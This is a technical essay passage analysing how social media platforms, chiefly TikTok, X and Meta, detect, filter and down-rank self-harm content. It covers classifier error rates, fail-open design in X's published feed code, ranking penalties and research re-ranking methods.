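The trained model in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless videos. It reached 96% precision only because about half of the test videos were harmful. In a set of one million videos where one in 1,000 was harmful, the same model would catch 920 of the 1,000 harmful videos but also flag about 34,000 harmless ones. Its precision would fall below 3%.

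*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* tested a specially built word list on 171,468 entries from 22 young people, of which 749 (0.44%) were related to suicide. The list had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.57. It wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of the other entries, but because suicide-related entries were so rare, these errors made up more than four in ten of its flags. GPT-4o mini had the same recall, but its F1 score of 0.51 implies a precision of about 0.36.

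Lowering the threshold catches more harmful videos, at a growing cost. The table extends the invented example to three settings of one filter.

| Threshold | Recall | Harmless videos flagged (rate) | Harmful videos missed | Harmless videos flagged (number) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.05% | 400 | 500 | 55% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Low | 98% | 5% | 20 | 49,950 | 2% |

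Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 300 more harmful videos and flags about 32 more harmless videos for each additional harmful one caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 80 more harmful videos and flags about 500 more harmless ones for each.

These errors affect some creators more than others, because a recovery diary is more likely than a cooking video to score high for self-harm. Suppose that 5,000 of the million videos offer support or describe recovery, and that the middle threshold flags 30% of them. The filter then withholds 1,500 supportive videos, although its error rate over all harmless videos is still only 1%. A platform that reports only the overall rate would hide how often it withholds videos that could help viewers.

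How low the threshold should be depends on what happens to a flagged video. Let *p* be the probability that a video is harmful, *M* the cost of letting a harmful video through and *F* the cost of acting against a harmless one. Acting does less expected damage than doing nothing when

> *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a wrongful removal were as bad as a missed harmful video, the platform should remove a video only when *p* is above 0.5. If wrongly keeping a video out of recommendations did a tenth as much damage, the feed filter should act above about 0.09. These damage ratios are invented, and the formula only works if the risk scores are accurate probabilities, but wrongly removing a video does more damage than wrongly filtering it. On TikTok, for example, a removal adds a strike that can contribute to a ban, whereas a feed filter leaves the video on the creator's profile.

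Platforms that set a low threshold still need a way to correct mistakes. TikTok lets creators appeal when it makes a video ineligible for the feed, but the reason appears in an analytics menu that they must first switch on. Removals are easier to notice because the app notifies the creator. According to the news site IT-Online, TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 and reinstated 8.8 million after further review. The reinstatement figure covers some wrongful removals, but not the harmless videos that TikTok kept out of feeds without removing them.

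The number of flags limits human review. IT-Online puts the removals at about 0.5% of uploads, which implies about 400 million uploads a day. At the middle threshold in the example, a self-harm filter would flag about 4.5 million of them daily. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take moderators more than 35,000 hours a day. A platform without that much moderator time has to accept a queue, raise its threshold for review or let software make more of the decisions.

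### Labels that arrive too late

A detector can identify a harmful video correctly and still protect nobody, if everyone who was going to see the video has already watched it. Recall counts that video as a success because it ignores when the label arrived. A measure of protection also has to take account of the views that came first:

> share of harmful views prevented = recall × share of views still to come when the label arrives

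If a filter catches 90% of harmful videos, but 40% of those videos' views happen before they are labeled, it prevents only 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, of harmful views. This assumes that the videos it catches and those it misses are equally popular. A better classifier could raise the figure to at most 60% if the delay stayed the same. Keeping videos with uncertain classifications out of recommendations until a slower check has finished would prevent more of these views, but it would also hold back harmless videos about current events.

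TikTok says that in 2024 more than 96% of the content its automated systems removed had received no views. ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos* reports that in the first quarter of 2026 TikTok removed 94.4% of violating videos within 24 hours and found 99.3% before any user reported them. TikTok removed 184 million videos that quarter, so the 24-hour rate implies that about 10 million stayed up for more than a day.

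Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report* gives a 24-hour rate of 86.5% for Nepal in the same quarter, compared with 96.3% in Kenya, although TikTok found more than 99% of the removed videos in both countries without a user report. A video found before any user reports it may still have been watched. According to HapaKenya's *TikTok Q2 2025 report details massive Global content enforcement* (2025), 92.9% of the 592,037 videos removed in Kenya in the second quarter of 2025 had no views, which leaves about 42,000 that at least one person had seen.

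All these rates are shares of the videos TikTok removed, so they leave out harmful videos it never found. Kieran Maynard's *TikTok — Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, an unofficial compilation of the data, shows that the global figures are calculated this way. A platform that hosted 1,000 harmful videos, removed 100 before anyone saw them and missed the other 900 could truthfully report that it had made every removal before any views. Estimates of prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content, are meant to account for the harmful content that platforms miss.

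The 24-hour rate also counts a removal after ten minutes the same as one after 23 hours, regardless of how many views the video had. The 24 hours can also start at different points. For videos that users in Singapore reported, TikTok said it had made 90.7% of removals within 24 hours of the report. A video could have been in circulation for weeks before it was reported and still have counted as removed within 24 hours.

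The speed figures quoted here combine all kinds of violations, so they don't show how quickly TikTok finds self-harm content. They also cover only removals, so they leave out how long TikTok takes to make a video ineligible for the For You feed when it doesn't remove it. During that time, the feed can still recommend the video.

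## Where the filter sits between the ranking and the screen

After a detector labels a post, another part of the system has to look up the label and keep the post out of the feed. Most platforms describe that step in a sentence or two, but X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers. X released an earlier version in 2023 and new code in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) covers the January release and quotes a promise by Elon Musk, X's owner, to repeat it every four weeks. Major updates came in May and August.

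### What X tries not to recommend

X's *Suicide and Self-harm policy* (2026) bans posts that encourage self-harm, share methods, discourage people from seeking help, or show self-harm without any context of recovery. It allows people to disclose past or ongoing self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and X responds to such posts with sources of help.

X's *Our approach to recommendations* has a separate list of what the company tries to keep out of recommendations. The list doesn't name self-harm, but it includes any post that automated systems flag as possibly breaking X's rules and that nobody has reviewed yet, so a post suspected of encouraging self-harm should qualify. Measure E1 in the UK code similarly applies to content that is only suspected. A stranger's account of current suicidal thoughts doesn't break X's rules, and nothing on the list stops the feed from recommending it, whereas Meta's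 guidelines would make the same post ineligible.

### From millions of posts to fifty

In the repository's README, X (2026) sets out the order of the stages as of May. A request starts by loading the user's recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. Two sources then supply candidates. One, called Thunder, holds recent posts in memory and returns those from followed accounts. The other, Phoenix, searches posts from the whole platform. It turns the user's history into a list of numbers **u**, turns each post into a list of numbers **p**, and retrieves the posts with the highest dot product:

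> similarity = *u*₁*p*₁ + *u*₂*p*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*p*ₙ

The sum is large when the two lists point in a similar direction, so if someone has mostly engaged with posts about despair, Phoenix is likely to retrieve more of them.

Ten filters then run before any scoring. They remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, paywalled posts, posts from authors the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted. Only the muted-word filter could stop self-harm content because of its subject, and only if the user has set it up. The August release is 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and it may well do some safety filtering at this stage too.

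Next, X scores the remaining posts by predicted engagement, much as Instagram does, and keeps the top ones. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the August code, X starts with a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows the user 35. It selects 15 extra posts because the visibility filter runs after the ranking and will drop some of the 50.

### The visibility check

The feed sends the 50 posts to a separate visibility service, which returns a verdict on each. According to codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, the feed requests one of two safety levels for each post. Posts from accounts the user follows get the ordinary level for a home timeline, and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow get a stricter level for recommendations.

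In the August code, the stricter level has 26 additional checks. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* uses spam to explain why. A classifier tuned for high recall also flags many harmless posts. The user loses little if the filter hides a stranger's harmless post, but if it hides a friend's, the user misses something they asked to receive.

X's "Under the hood" tool, which it began testing in August, gives some users a monthly report that shows such labels on their own posts. In Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker* (2026), a web developer describes downloading the report for July and finding that two of their 383 posts had a label for possible spam. The report listed the label's effect as "Post hidden from recommendations to non-followers" but didn't show which two posts had it.

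The lighter treatment of followed accounts makes sense for spam but is harder to defend for self-harm content. A teenager in distress may follow accounts that post little else, and following them doesn't make the posts safer. *Amid onslaught of lawsuits, Instagram and Facebook will start hiding posts* (Ortutay, 2024) reports that Meta made a similar distinction until January 2024. It tried not to recommend self-harm posts to teenagers but still showed them those from accounts they followed.

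Once the verdicts are back, a short function decides which posts to remove. Unofficial documentation on Mintlify reproduces the January version, which has four possible cases:

| What the function receives for a post | What it does |
|---|---|
| A safety result with the action "drop" | Removes the post |
| A safety result with any other action | Keeps the post |
| Any other reason for filtering | Removes the post |
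| No reason at all | Keeps the post |

A post with a safety result can stay in the feed if the action is milder than "drop", although codepointer describes the filter as dropping any flagged post. In the August code, the service can allow a post, drop it or put it behind a warning screen that the user can tap through. A warning might suit a news photograph, but it wouldn't satisfy a rule against recommending self-harm content, because the post still takes up a place in the feed and a curious or distressed user can open it.

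If the filter removes a post, replies that depend on it can disappear as well, including any that offered the author help.

### When no verdict arrives

A safety check sometimes returns no result, for example because a server is overloaded or a request takes too long. A system that shows the post anyway fails open, and one that withholds it fails closed.

The empty result in the last row of the table can mean that the service checked the post and found nothing wrong, which is presumably the usual case, or that the lookup failed and left the field blank. The function treats the two alike, so if a failed lookup reaches it as a blank, the function fails open and the post stays in the feed. X may prevent that earlier in the pipeline. The README mentions "configurable error handling" for the whole pipeline, and with the right setting a failed lookup could stop the request or discard the posts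 before the function runs.

The August code separates the two cases at one point. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* examines the file that supplies safety labels and finds that it returns a list of failed lookups along with the labels it found. The feed could therefore withhold the posts whose lookups failed, but that file doesn't show whether it does.

Other filters in the same feed fail closed. The age filter removes a post if it can't determine when the post was published. Another filter removes posts whose text or author failed to load, and the August feed also drops a reply if the post it answers didn't load. These rules mainly keep stale or broken posts from appearing. X's engineers therefore had a simple way to fail closed and used it for missing dates and text, but the January function keeps a post whose safety result is empty.

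How much this matters depends on how often lookups fail. If the classifier has recall *r*, and a share *q* of lookups fail and leave the post in the feed, the share of harmful posts the system stops is

> effective recall = (1 − *q*) × *r*

With a recall of 90% and one failure in 1,000 lookups, effective recall is 89.9%, so the classifier's own misses matter far more than the failed lookups. But if every lookup fails for one hour in a day, anyone using the app during that hour has no protection from this filter. Assuming steady traffic, effective recall over the day is still about 86%, so the daily average largely conceals the outage.

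Failing closed during the same outage would remove all 50 posts and leave the screen blank, so a company has a strong commercial reason to fail open. But it could fail closed only for children, or only for posts from strangers, which would leave posts from followed accounts in the feed. It could also keep a stock of posts that have already passed the check and show those until the service recovers.

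### Looking for a self-harm rule in the code

The README describes the visibility filter as removing posts that are "deleted/spam/violence/gore etc." Mintlify's longer list adds adult content, copyright violations and suspended accounts. A separate system called Grox classifies posts as users publish them. According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, Grox checks for spam, adult content and signs that a post may go viral, and analyses images and video. It also enforces a set of policies, abbreviated in the README as PTOS.

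None of these descriptions mentions self-harm, but that is weak evidence that X has no rule for it. The README's list is explicitly incomplete, and a self-harm rule could fall under general policy enforcement. X also left some of the rule files out of the August release, according to *What's missing*, a guide to the repository. The available descriptions therefore don't show whether a self-harm label exists, or whether such a label would drop a post or only put a warning on it.

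X also withheld the instructions it gives its language models and several of the severity cutoffs, which appear in the code as 9.99. These cutoffs are the threshold *t* in the rule "drop *i* if *c*(*i*) ≥ *t*". If the scores run from 0 to 1, a cutoff of 9.99 would never remove anything, so it must be a placeholder. The published code shows that X compares a score with a limit, but not how strict the limit is.

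The stated reason for leaving out the instructions is to make the system harder to game. That concern is reasonable for self-harm content, since some users already change their wording to avoid moderation. It's a weaker reason to withhold every measure of performance, because X could publish a self-harm filter's recall without telling anyone how to get past it.

### What published code can't prove

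Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people could now see the systems that filter out rule-breaking content. They can see much of the structure, but, as Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* points out, they can't confirm that X runs the same code. The ranking model X uses in production is also larger than the one it published.

The settings can also differ from user to user. X's *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* says the company constantly runs experiments that may limit the reach of some posts. In the August code, a safety label can have an expiry date, apply only in certain countries or to certain viewers, or belong to an experiment, so a post's label can have no effect for a particular viewer. The published code doesn't show how often X uses these options.

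"Under the hood" provides some evidence about the live system because its reports come from real accounts, but it covers only labels. *Demoted, but not labelled* found that the code for reply spam exempts government accounts and accounts with a high internal reputation from a label, but can set their replies' ranking scores to zero. If the tool's reports contain only labels, the account holders wouldn't learn of the demotion. Parents and regulators also can't learn which posts a child was shown from a report to an author about hidden posts.

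Researchers had raised the broader objection in January, in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the release was "redacted" and that it wasn't really possible to audit the system with it. The August release answers part of this criticism by adding filters and ranking weights. Outsiders can now check the design for obvious holes, such as a warning verdict that leaves a post in the feed. But they can't tell from the published code whether a well-designed filter has a badly chosen cutoff.

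### Filtering early or late

The main argument for filtering late is cost. According to Mintlify's documentation, calling the outside service for every candidate would be too expensive. With 3,000 candidates, checking before scoring would need 60 times as many lookups as checking only the final 50.

Late filtering can leave gaps. X's 15 spare posts are enough if the filter drops no more than 30% of the selection. That is probably plenty for most users, but it is much less likely to be enough for someone whose history has filled the top of the ranking with harmful posts.

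In an invented example, 100 of a user's 3,000 candidates are harmful, the model ranks all 100 at the top, and the filter catches 90% of them. A late filter receives 50 harmful posts and drops 45, so the user sees five harmful posts and 30 of the 35 places are empty. If the app then requests another batch, the filter receives the other 50 and misses five more, for a total of ten. An early filter removes 90 of the 100 before the ranking, and the ten it missed appear at the top of a full feed because they still rank highest. Moving the filter before the ranking avoids the empty places, but ten harmful posts still reach the user because the filter is no better at recognising them.

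One safety advantage of late filtering is that it can use newer labels. X stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and can build the user's next feed from them without retrieving and scoring posts again. If someone labels a post during those three minutes, a check made before scoring will miss the label, but a check on the final selection can catch it if X repeats that check each time it reuses the stored posts.

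A platform can also filter both early and late. For Instagram's main feed, Meta starts early. According to its *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, the first step gathers public posts that follow Meta's quality and integrity rules. X could similarly leave labelled posts out of the collection that Phoenix searches. Followers would still get them, because Thunder supplies posts from followed accounts separately. But a shared collection can't easily handle a label that applies only to children or only in one country, so X would still need a check for each viewer at the end.

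Hiding a post at the last step also removes only part of its influence on the rest of the system. A user who never sees the post can't react to it, so it adds nothing to their history. But the history may already contain similar posts that the user watched before anyone labelled them, and Phoenix will keep retrieving posts like those. Each new batch gives the filter more chances to miss one. Followers can still like and share a post that X hides from non-followers, and those reactions can become training data.

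X could delete labelled posts from users' histories and from the training data. According to *What's missing*, X hasn't published how it builds users' histories, so outsiders can't tell whether it does this. An early filter wouldn't solve this problem by itself either, because the history is an input to retrieval and already exists when the request begins.

### Recommendations outside the feed

Apps recommend content in many places besides the main feed, and a filter works only where engineers have installed it. In *Our approach to recommendations*, X names four places where it may withhold a post: recommendations in the home timeline from accounts the user doesn't follow, the top section of replies, the "For you" tab in Explore, and push notifications. According to the same page, X also recommends content by email, on topic pages and in the tab for Spaces, its live audio rooms. X doesn't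 promise to filter recommendations in these other places, though it may do so.

The evidence at the Molly Russell inquest included an email from Pinterest offering her "depression pins". Even a perfect filter on Pinterest's home feed wouldn't have stopped that email unless the email system used the same filter.

X's *Our range of enforcement options* lists restrictions for posts that break its rules, including removing a post from search results, trends, recommended notifications and both home timelines, or leaving it visible only on the author's profile. X says a restriction "can include" these measures, so a post removed from one place may still appear in another.

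Features that suggest topics can cause the same problem without recommending a particular post. *Pervasive by Design* (2025), the Molly Rose Foundation's report on TikTok and Instagram, describes one such feature that the foundation encountered in its tests. Many of the suggested topics concerned suicide, self-harm and depression, and some romanticised teenage suicide or led to material on methods. A filter that checks each video for a safety label misses these suggestions because they are text, not videos. The platform needs a separate rule for the suggestions, and another check on the videos that appear when a child taps one.

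The UK code also has gaps, because measure E1 excludes search and account suggestions, although other duties in the Act may still apply to them. X, for example, places a "Who to follow" box at the sixth position in the For You feed. It tries not to recommend accounts that recently broke its rules, but someone who posts every day about their suicidal thoughts may not have broken any. If a user follows the suggested account, its posts move to the more lenient safety level, and the 26 additional checks no longer apply.

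## How ranking weighs safety against engagement

A safety filter either drops an item or keeps it, and every item it keeps competes for a place in the feed on its ranking score, even if its risk score is just below the threshold. Platforms can also build risk into the ranking, and how they do this affects which users the ranking protects.

### The usual score

To combine its predictions of a user's actions into one score, a ranking system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

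> engagement = *a*₁ × P(like) + *a*₂ × P(reply) + *a*₃ × P(share) + … − *a*ₙ × P(report)

The code that X released in January 2026 makes 15 such predictions for each post, according to PPC Land. They include predictions of likes, replies and dwell time. Four others, which have negative weights, estimate how likely the user is to report the post, block its author, mute its author, or press "not interested".

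The company chooses the ranking weights, and its choice can make a feed more or less harmful even without a safety classifier. Facebook once gave emoji reactions, including "angry", five times the weight of a like. When it cut the weight of "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users received less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before (Nieman Lab, 2021, summarising a Washington Post report on internal documents).

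The Knight First Amendment Institute analyzed the code that Twitter released in 2023 and welcomed the apparent absence of dwell time from the formula, because rewarding it amplifies posts that people can't help staring at. X's 2026 list includes dwell time. The institute also approved of the high weight on predicted negative feedback, which lets users teach the system what they don't want.

Negative weights lower the rank of posts that a user is likely to reject, but those aren't necessarily the posts that may harm them. If someone in distress lingers on posts about self-harm but never reports them, the model will predict a low chance of a report, and the negative weights will barely affect the score.

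### A penalty for risk

A platform can subtract a penalty based on the classifier's risk score:

> score = engagement − *w* × risk

The weight *w* determines how much predicted engagement the platform will give up to avoid risk. In the invented example below, a harmful item has a risk score of 0.60, while a safe item has a risk score of 0.05 and predicted engagement of 0.40.

| User's predicted engagement with the harmful item | *w* | Harmful item's score | Safe item's score | Ranked first |
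|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.375 | Harmful |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Safe |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | Harmful |

Doubling *w* protects the user with a predicted engagement of 0.90, but not the one with 0.98. The safe item ranks higher only if *w* is greater than the difference in engagement divided by the difference in risk, which is 0.91 for the first user and 1.05 for the second. A given penalty is therefore most likely to fail for the people most drawn to the material, who may be the ones most in need of protection.

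Setting *w* to 2 would rank the harmful item below the other one for every user, because the engagement scores here can't differ by more than 1. But the weight a platform needs also depends on the classifier. If the harmful item uses coded language and gets a risk score of only 0.15, *w* has to exceed 5 even for the first user. At that weight, a recovery diary with a risk score of 0.30 loses 1.5 points and can't outrank an ordinary video.

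Some systems cut a score by a percentage instead. According to Nieman Lab, Facebook could halve the score of a post it suspected was bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed. Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* describes an internal report from October 2019, which found that a post could still be among the first a user saw after a 90% cut, because the engagement algorithms had amplified some posts hundreds of times. For example, a post whose score had been multiplied by 300 would still have 30 times its original score after a 90% cut. Those documents mostly concern hateful, political and misleading posts, but the arithmetic is the same for self-harm content.

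### Exclusion

Under a hard exclusion, predicted engagement doesn't affect whether an item is removed. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 removes the harmful item for both users. This is why measure E1 in the UK code, which specifies exclusion, is stricter than E2, which also allows demotion.

If a platform only excludes items above a risk threshold of, say, 0.5, it treats an item with a score of 0.49 as if it had no risk. To avoid this, it can also penalise items below the threshold.

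Hard rules can run fast enough for a large feed. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (2026) describes a system that reorders an advertising feed under strict business rules. It handles over a billion requests a day and has about 40 milliseconds to answer each. In a 14-day test on live traffic, it followed the rules 100% of the time and earned 6.8% more revenue per thousand views than the system it replaced, so a hard rule doesn't have to reduce revenue if the rest of the ranking improves.

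But a business rule is presumably something the software can check exactly, whereas a self-harm filter has to rely on a classifier's estimate.

### A limit on average risk

Instead of choosing a weight, a platform can choose how much risk it will accept:

> maximise expected engagement, subject to expected risk ≤ α

Engineers commonly solve such problems with a multiplier, which does the job of *w* in the penalty formula except that the system adjusts it automatically. *LWGR* (2026), a paper on training generative recommenders, uses a standard rule for this. Applied to risk, it reads:

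> new *w* = max(0, *w* + η × (measured risk − α))

Here η sets the step size. If measured risk is above the limit, *w* rises and risky items lose more points. If it is below the limit, *w* falls, but never below zero.

Automatic adjustment is useful because other changes to a recommender can make a fixed weight inadequate. In *ACT*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on YouTube with a modified ranking model that they knew would lower a secondary metric, described only as a video property. The metric fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with automatically adjusted weights. For comparison, routine retraining of the model typically moves it by 0.8%. A fixed safety weight could likewise become too low over time as other parts of the recommender change.

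Instead of using a multiplier, ACT searches for the smallest weights that satisfy every limit, and repeats the search regularly, for example daily. If the ranking already meets a limit, that limit's weight goes to zero. The search relies on random pairs of videos that YouTube shows in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests, so a platform using ACT to limit self-harm content would have to filter those pairs before showing them.

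A limit on average risk can leave the most strongly drawn users unprotected. Suppose each user's feed has room for one of the two items in the table. Predicted engagement with the harmful item is 0.98 for 5% of users and 0.90 for everyone else, and α is 0.08. At *w* = 1, the 95% get the safe item and the 5% get the harmful one. Average risk is then

> 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0775

This is below the limit, so the system doesn't raise *w*. The multiplier is working as designed. When the limit applies only to the average, a system that maximises engagement will use what the limit allows to show the harmful item to the users most drawn to it.

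A separate limit for each user's list would prevent this. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a multiplier that changes each time the system adds an item to a list, so a choice that breaks the limit makes a similar choice less likely in the next position. The paper deals with secondary objectives in general, not with safety. For self-harm content, the correction would come only after the first harmful item had entered the list.

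### Conformal risk control

A multiplier changes with measured risk but doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold for new users. Conformal risk control, which De Toni and colleagues tested on the Kuaishou data, does guarantee this, but only on average.

It begins by giving each item a score for how acceptable it is likely to be to the user, and keeps those that reach a threshold λ:

> *T*(*u*) = all items *i* with *s*(*u*, *i*) ≥ λ

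The ranking model then picks the best items from this filtered set. Raising λ removes more items. The method takes the lowest λ that satisfies the calibration rule given earlier, where *R*(λ) is the average share of flagged items in the recommendations to *n* past users:

> *n*/(*n*+1) × *R*(λ) + 1/(*n*+1) ≤ α

With 999 users and a limit of 1%, this becomes 0.999 × *R*(λ) + 0.001 ≤ 0.01, so the measured share can be at most about 0.90%. With only 99 users, the second term would equal the 1% limit, so the measured share would have to be zero.

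The guarantee holds for any ranking model without retraining, as long as new users resemble those in the sample. The paper also assumes that what a user considers unwanted stays the same over time, which may not be true of someone whose mental health is getting worse.

The guarantee also allows very uneven results. Suppose 100,000 children each receive 20 videos. If 1,000 of them get only harmful videos and the other 99,000 get none, the average share of harmful videos is 1%. The average is also 1% if one child in five gets a single harmful video, so the calibration rule treats the two outcomes as equally safe.

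### Replacing what the filter removes

Filtering can leave too few items to fill a list. In an example from De Toni and colleagues, one video has a relevance score of 5 and three others have a score of 1. If the user doesn't want the top video, a system that filters by relevance can remove it only with a threshold above 5, which also removes the other three.

The researchers therefore top up the filtered set with videos that the user has already watched for more than a minimum share of their length and didn't report. The ranking model chooses from the combined set. Rewatching is not unusual on Kuaishou, where on average 2.6% of the videos people watched were repeats.

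In the experiments, the system recommended 20 videos at a time to 5,657 users, using four different scoring models. The share of flagged videos stayed at or below the target with all four. Removing videos without replacing them shortened the lists and made the ranking much worse. Replacing them with videos the user had already seen limited the loss. But when the researchers set no minimum for how long the user had watched a replacement the first time, users flagged some replacements on the second viewing and the system missed its target. It met the target when replacements had to be videos the user had at least partly watched.

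The replacement step could itself recommend self-harm content. If a distressed teenager has watched a video about self-harm to the end without reporting it, the system counts it as a safe replacement. A platform would need a separate safety check on replacements before using the method for self-harm content.

### How rarely users complain

The Kuaishou records cover one month in 2022. De Toni and colleagues excluded the sampled users who gave no negative feedback, about 71% of the total. The remaining users watched a median of 4,623 videos, and more than 95% of them flagged at most 1% of the videos they watched, so their unfiltered feeds already met a 1% limit on flagged videos.

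The roughly 40% of users who flagged at least one video in 1,000 had a disproportionate effect on the shared threshold, which may have made the filter stricter than necessary for everyone else. De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold separately for each user. But if each earlier list of recommendations counts as one record, a 1% limit requires at least 99 lists with no flagged videos, which a new account doesn't have. *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (2026) mentions newer methods that make separate decisions for each user or estimate how risk varies with conditions.

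About 8% of the Kuaishou users saw a video again after reporting it. Another 8% or so reported a video they had previously watched without complaint. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) describes a similar problem on TikTok, where researchers at Northwestern University found that negative feedback changed the feed only temporarily. The unwanted videos gradually came back unless users kept repeating the feedback.

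The method controls exposure to content that users flag, which isn't the same as self-harm content. Someone may flag a recovery diary because the subject upsets them, or watch a long run of hopeless videos and flag none. A platform could use moderators' labels instead of users' flags, since the calibration rule works with other measures of harm. It would then need a label for every video in the calibration lists, and any harmful video that moderators mislabelled would count as safe.

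### Re-ranking with language models

*Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reorders lists by harm alone. The system shows a language model two items at a time and asks which is harmful. The harmful item gets a point. If the model judges both harmless, neither gets one. After comparing every pair, the system puts the items with the fewest points first.

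The researchers used YouTube videos labelled for six kinds of harm, including physical harm, hate and clickbait. Self-harm had no category of its own. They built lists of 20 videos, 10% to 50% of them harmful, and gave the model text such as video descriptions but no images. They scored the order of each list from 0 (all harmful videos first) to 1 (all harmful videos last). For lists that were half harmful, GPT-3.5 Turbo with a written definition of harm raised the average score from about 0.49 to 0.74. It also beat moderation tools from OpenAI and Google, though the method only roughly matched them on a separate set of toxic comments.

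The paper also reports that 74.8% of the first five videos in the half-harmful lists were harmless before re-ranking and 86.1% afterwards. These two figures are hard to interpret, because about 50% of the first five videos should be harmless in a randomly ordered list of this kind.

All 20 videos stay in the list. Oak and colleagues preferred this to deletion because it preserves free expression, and they cite evidence that people are less likely to interact with items further down. Ranking harmful videos lower may be enough on a page of thumbnails, where a user picks one or two, but in a feed that plays one video after another, anyone who watches all 20 sees every harmful one.

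Speed is another obstacle. Twenty items make 190 pairs, and the system shows the model each pair in both orders, so each list takes 380 queries. That many queries are hard to finish in the few tens of milliseconds a ranking stage may have. Scoring each video once, when its creator uploads it, would take much less computation.

### Penalties that depend on the user

A fixed penalty fails first for the most strongly drawn users, so one remedy is to increase it for people at risk. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a formula called RankAid:

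> score = max(0, relevance − *a* × *v* × risk + *b* × *v* × benefit)

*v* is the user's vulnerability, from 0 for a stable state to 1 for an extreme crisis. Benefit is an estimate of how much an item might comfort the user or shift their attention. When *v* is 0, the ranking doesn't change. As *v* rises, harmful items lose points and beneficial ones gain them, with *a* and *b* setting the strength of these two adjustments.

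The researchers tested RankAid on a standard set of film ratings. A language model scored each film's risk and benefit from its synopsis, and labelled 18% of the films harmful. With *a* and *b* both at 0.2, harmful films made up 9.2% of the top ten recommendations at *v* = 0 and none at *v* = 0.56. By *v* = 1, therapeutic films had risen from 53% of recommendations to 97%. Accuracy, measured by how near the top the system placed the films that users had rated highly, fell by almost a third, from 0.220 to 0.150, a decline the paper describes as slight.

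The zero means the top ten contained no films the language model had labelled harmful. The re-ranking used the same model's risk scores, so the result doesn't show that the recommendations would have been safe for a person in crisis. The researchers also invented the vulnerability scores, raising *v* from 0 to 1 for every user.

The same settings might have little effect in a feed where predictions are far apart. In the earlier example, even at *v* = 1, the harmful item would score 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78. The safe item, with the highest possible benefit, would score only 0.59. Setting *a* to 1 would restore the *w* = 1 penalty, but that penalty did not keep the harmful item below the safe one for the user with a predicted engagement of 0.98.

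*SafeCRS* trains language models to recommend films and games in conversation while respecting sensitivities inferred from what the user has written, such as a history of self-harm or a fear of needles. Each film has a risk score for each sensitivity, based on parental guides. If viewers have tagged a film for a specific trigger, it gets the maximum score for that sensitivity, even if its ratings in other categories are mild. During training, the model loses 1 point for ranking an unsafe film first and 0.39 for ranking one fifth, because users are more likely to act on the first suggestion.

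On the film benchmark, 35.1% of GPT-5.2's top five recommendations violated the user's inferred constraint, compared with 1.2% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with SafeCRS. For games, the rates were 4.0% and 1.9%. GPT-5.2 had no added safety mechanism, so the comparison doesn't show how well it could have done with suitable instructions. Greater safety came with somewhat lower accuracy for films. The trained model's top ten included 11.1% of the films that people had recommended in those conversations, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2.

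Human raters judged fewer than 0.5% of the recommendations from two other SafeCRS models to be violations. But in an audit of 50 test cases from the benchmark, the films listed as correct answers met the user's constraint only 74% of the time. The approach also depends on detailed guides written by people who have seen the film, and no such guide exists for a newly uploaded video.

### Which methods have run on live feeds

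The tests of conformal risk control, pairwise re-ranking, RankAid and SafeCRS all used stored data, benchmarks or simulated users. No real person reacts to the new list in these tests, so they can't measure harm that builds up over time or whether users go looking for videos they no longer see.

ACT and the advertising system ran on live traffic, but not for self-harm. The closest live test was of *Shape Your Feed* (2026), a system that lets users say what they want more or less of. It uses language models, stores users' negative interests in a profile, and blocks matching items or ranks them lower. In a test of several months with adults in the US and Canada, users gave less explicit negative feedback than with the existing feed. Adding only the preference buttons increased clicks on the controls by 3.3% but did not significantly improve the feed, so the improvement depended on the system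 acting on users' preferences.

Researchers can also test a ranking without a platform's help. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes earlier field experiments that used browser extensions to reorder real feeds as people scrolled, some to reduce partisan animosity. A similar experiment could test a safety penalty on adult volunteers, although browser extensions can't easily alter a feed inside a phone app.

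### The privacy cost of inferring vulnerability

Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues assume that other software will supply the value of *v* that RankAid needs, for example by analysing what people write. Because they treat vulnerability as changeable, the platform would have to keep monitoring each user and updating what is in effect a record of their mental health. An employee could misuse the record, a hacker could steal it, and the company might be tempted to use it for advertising.

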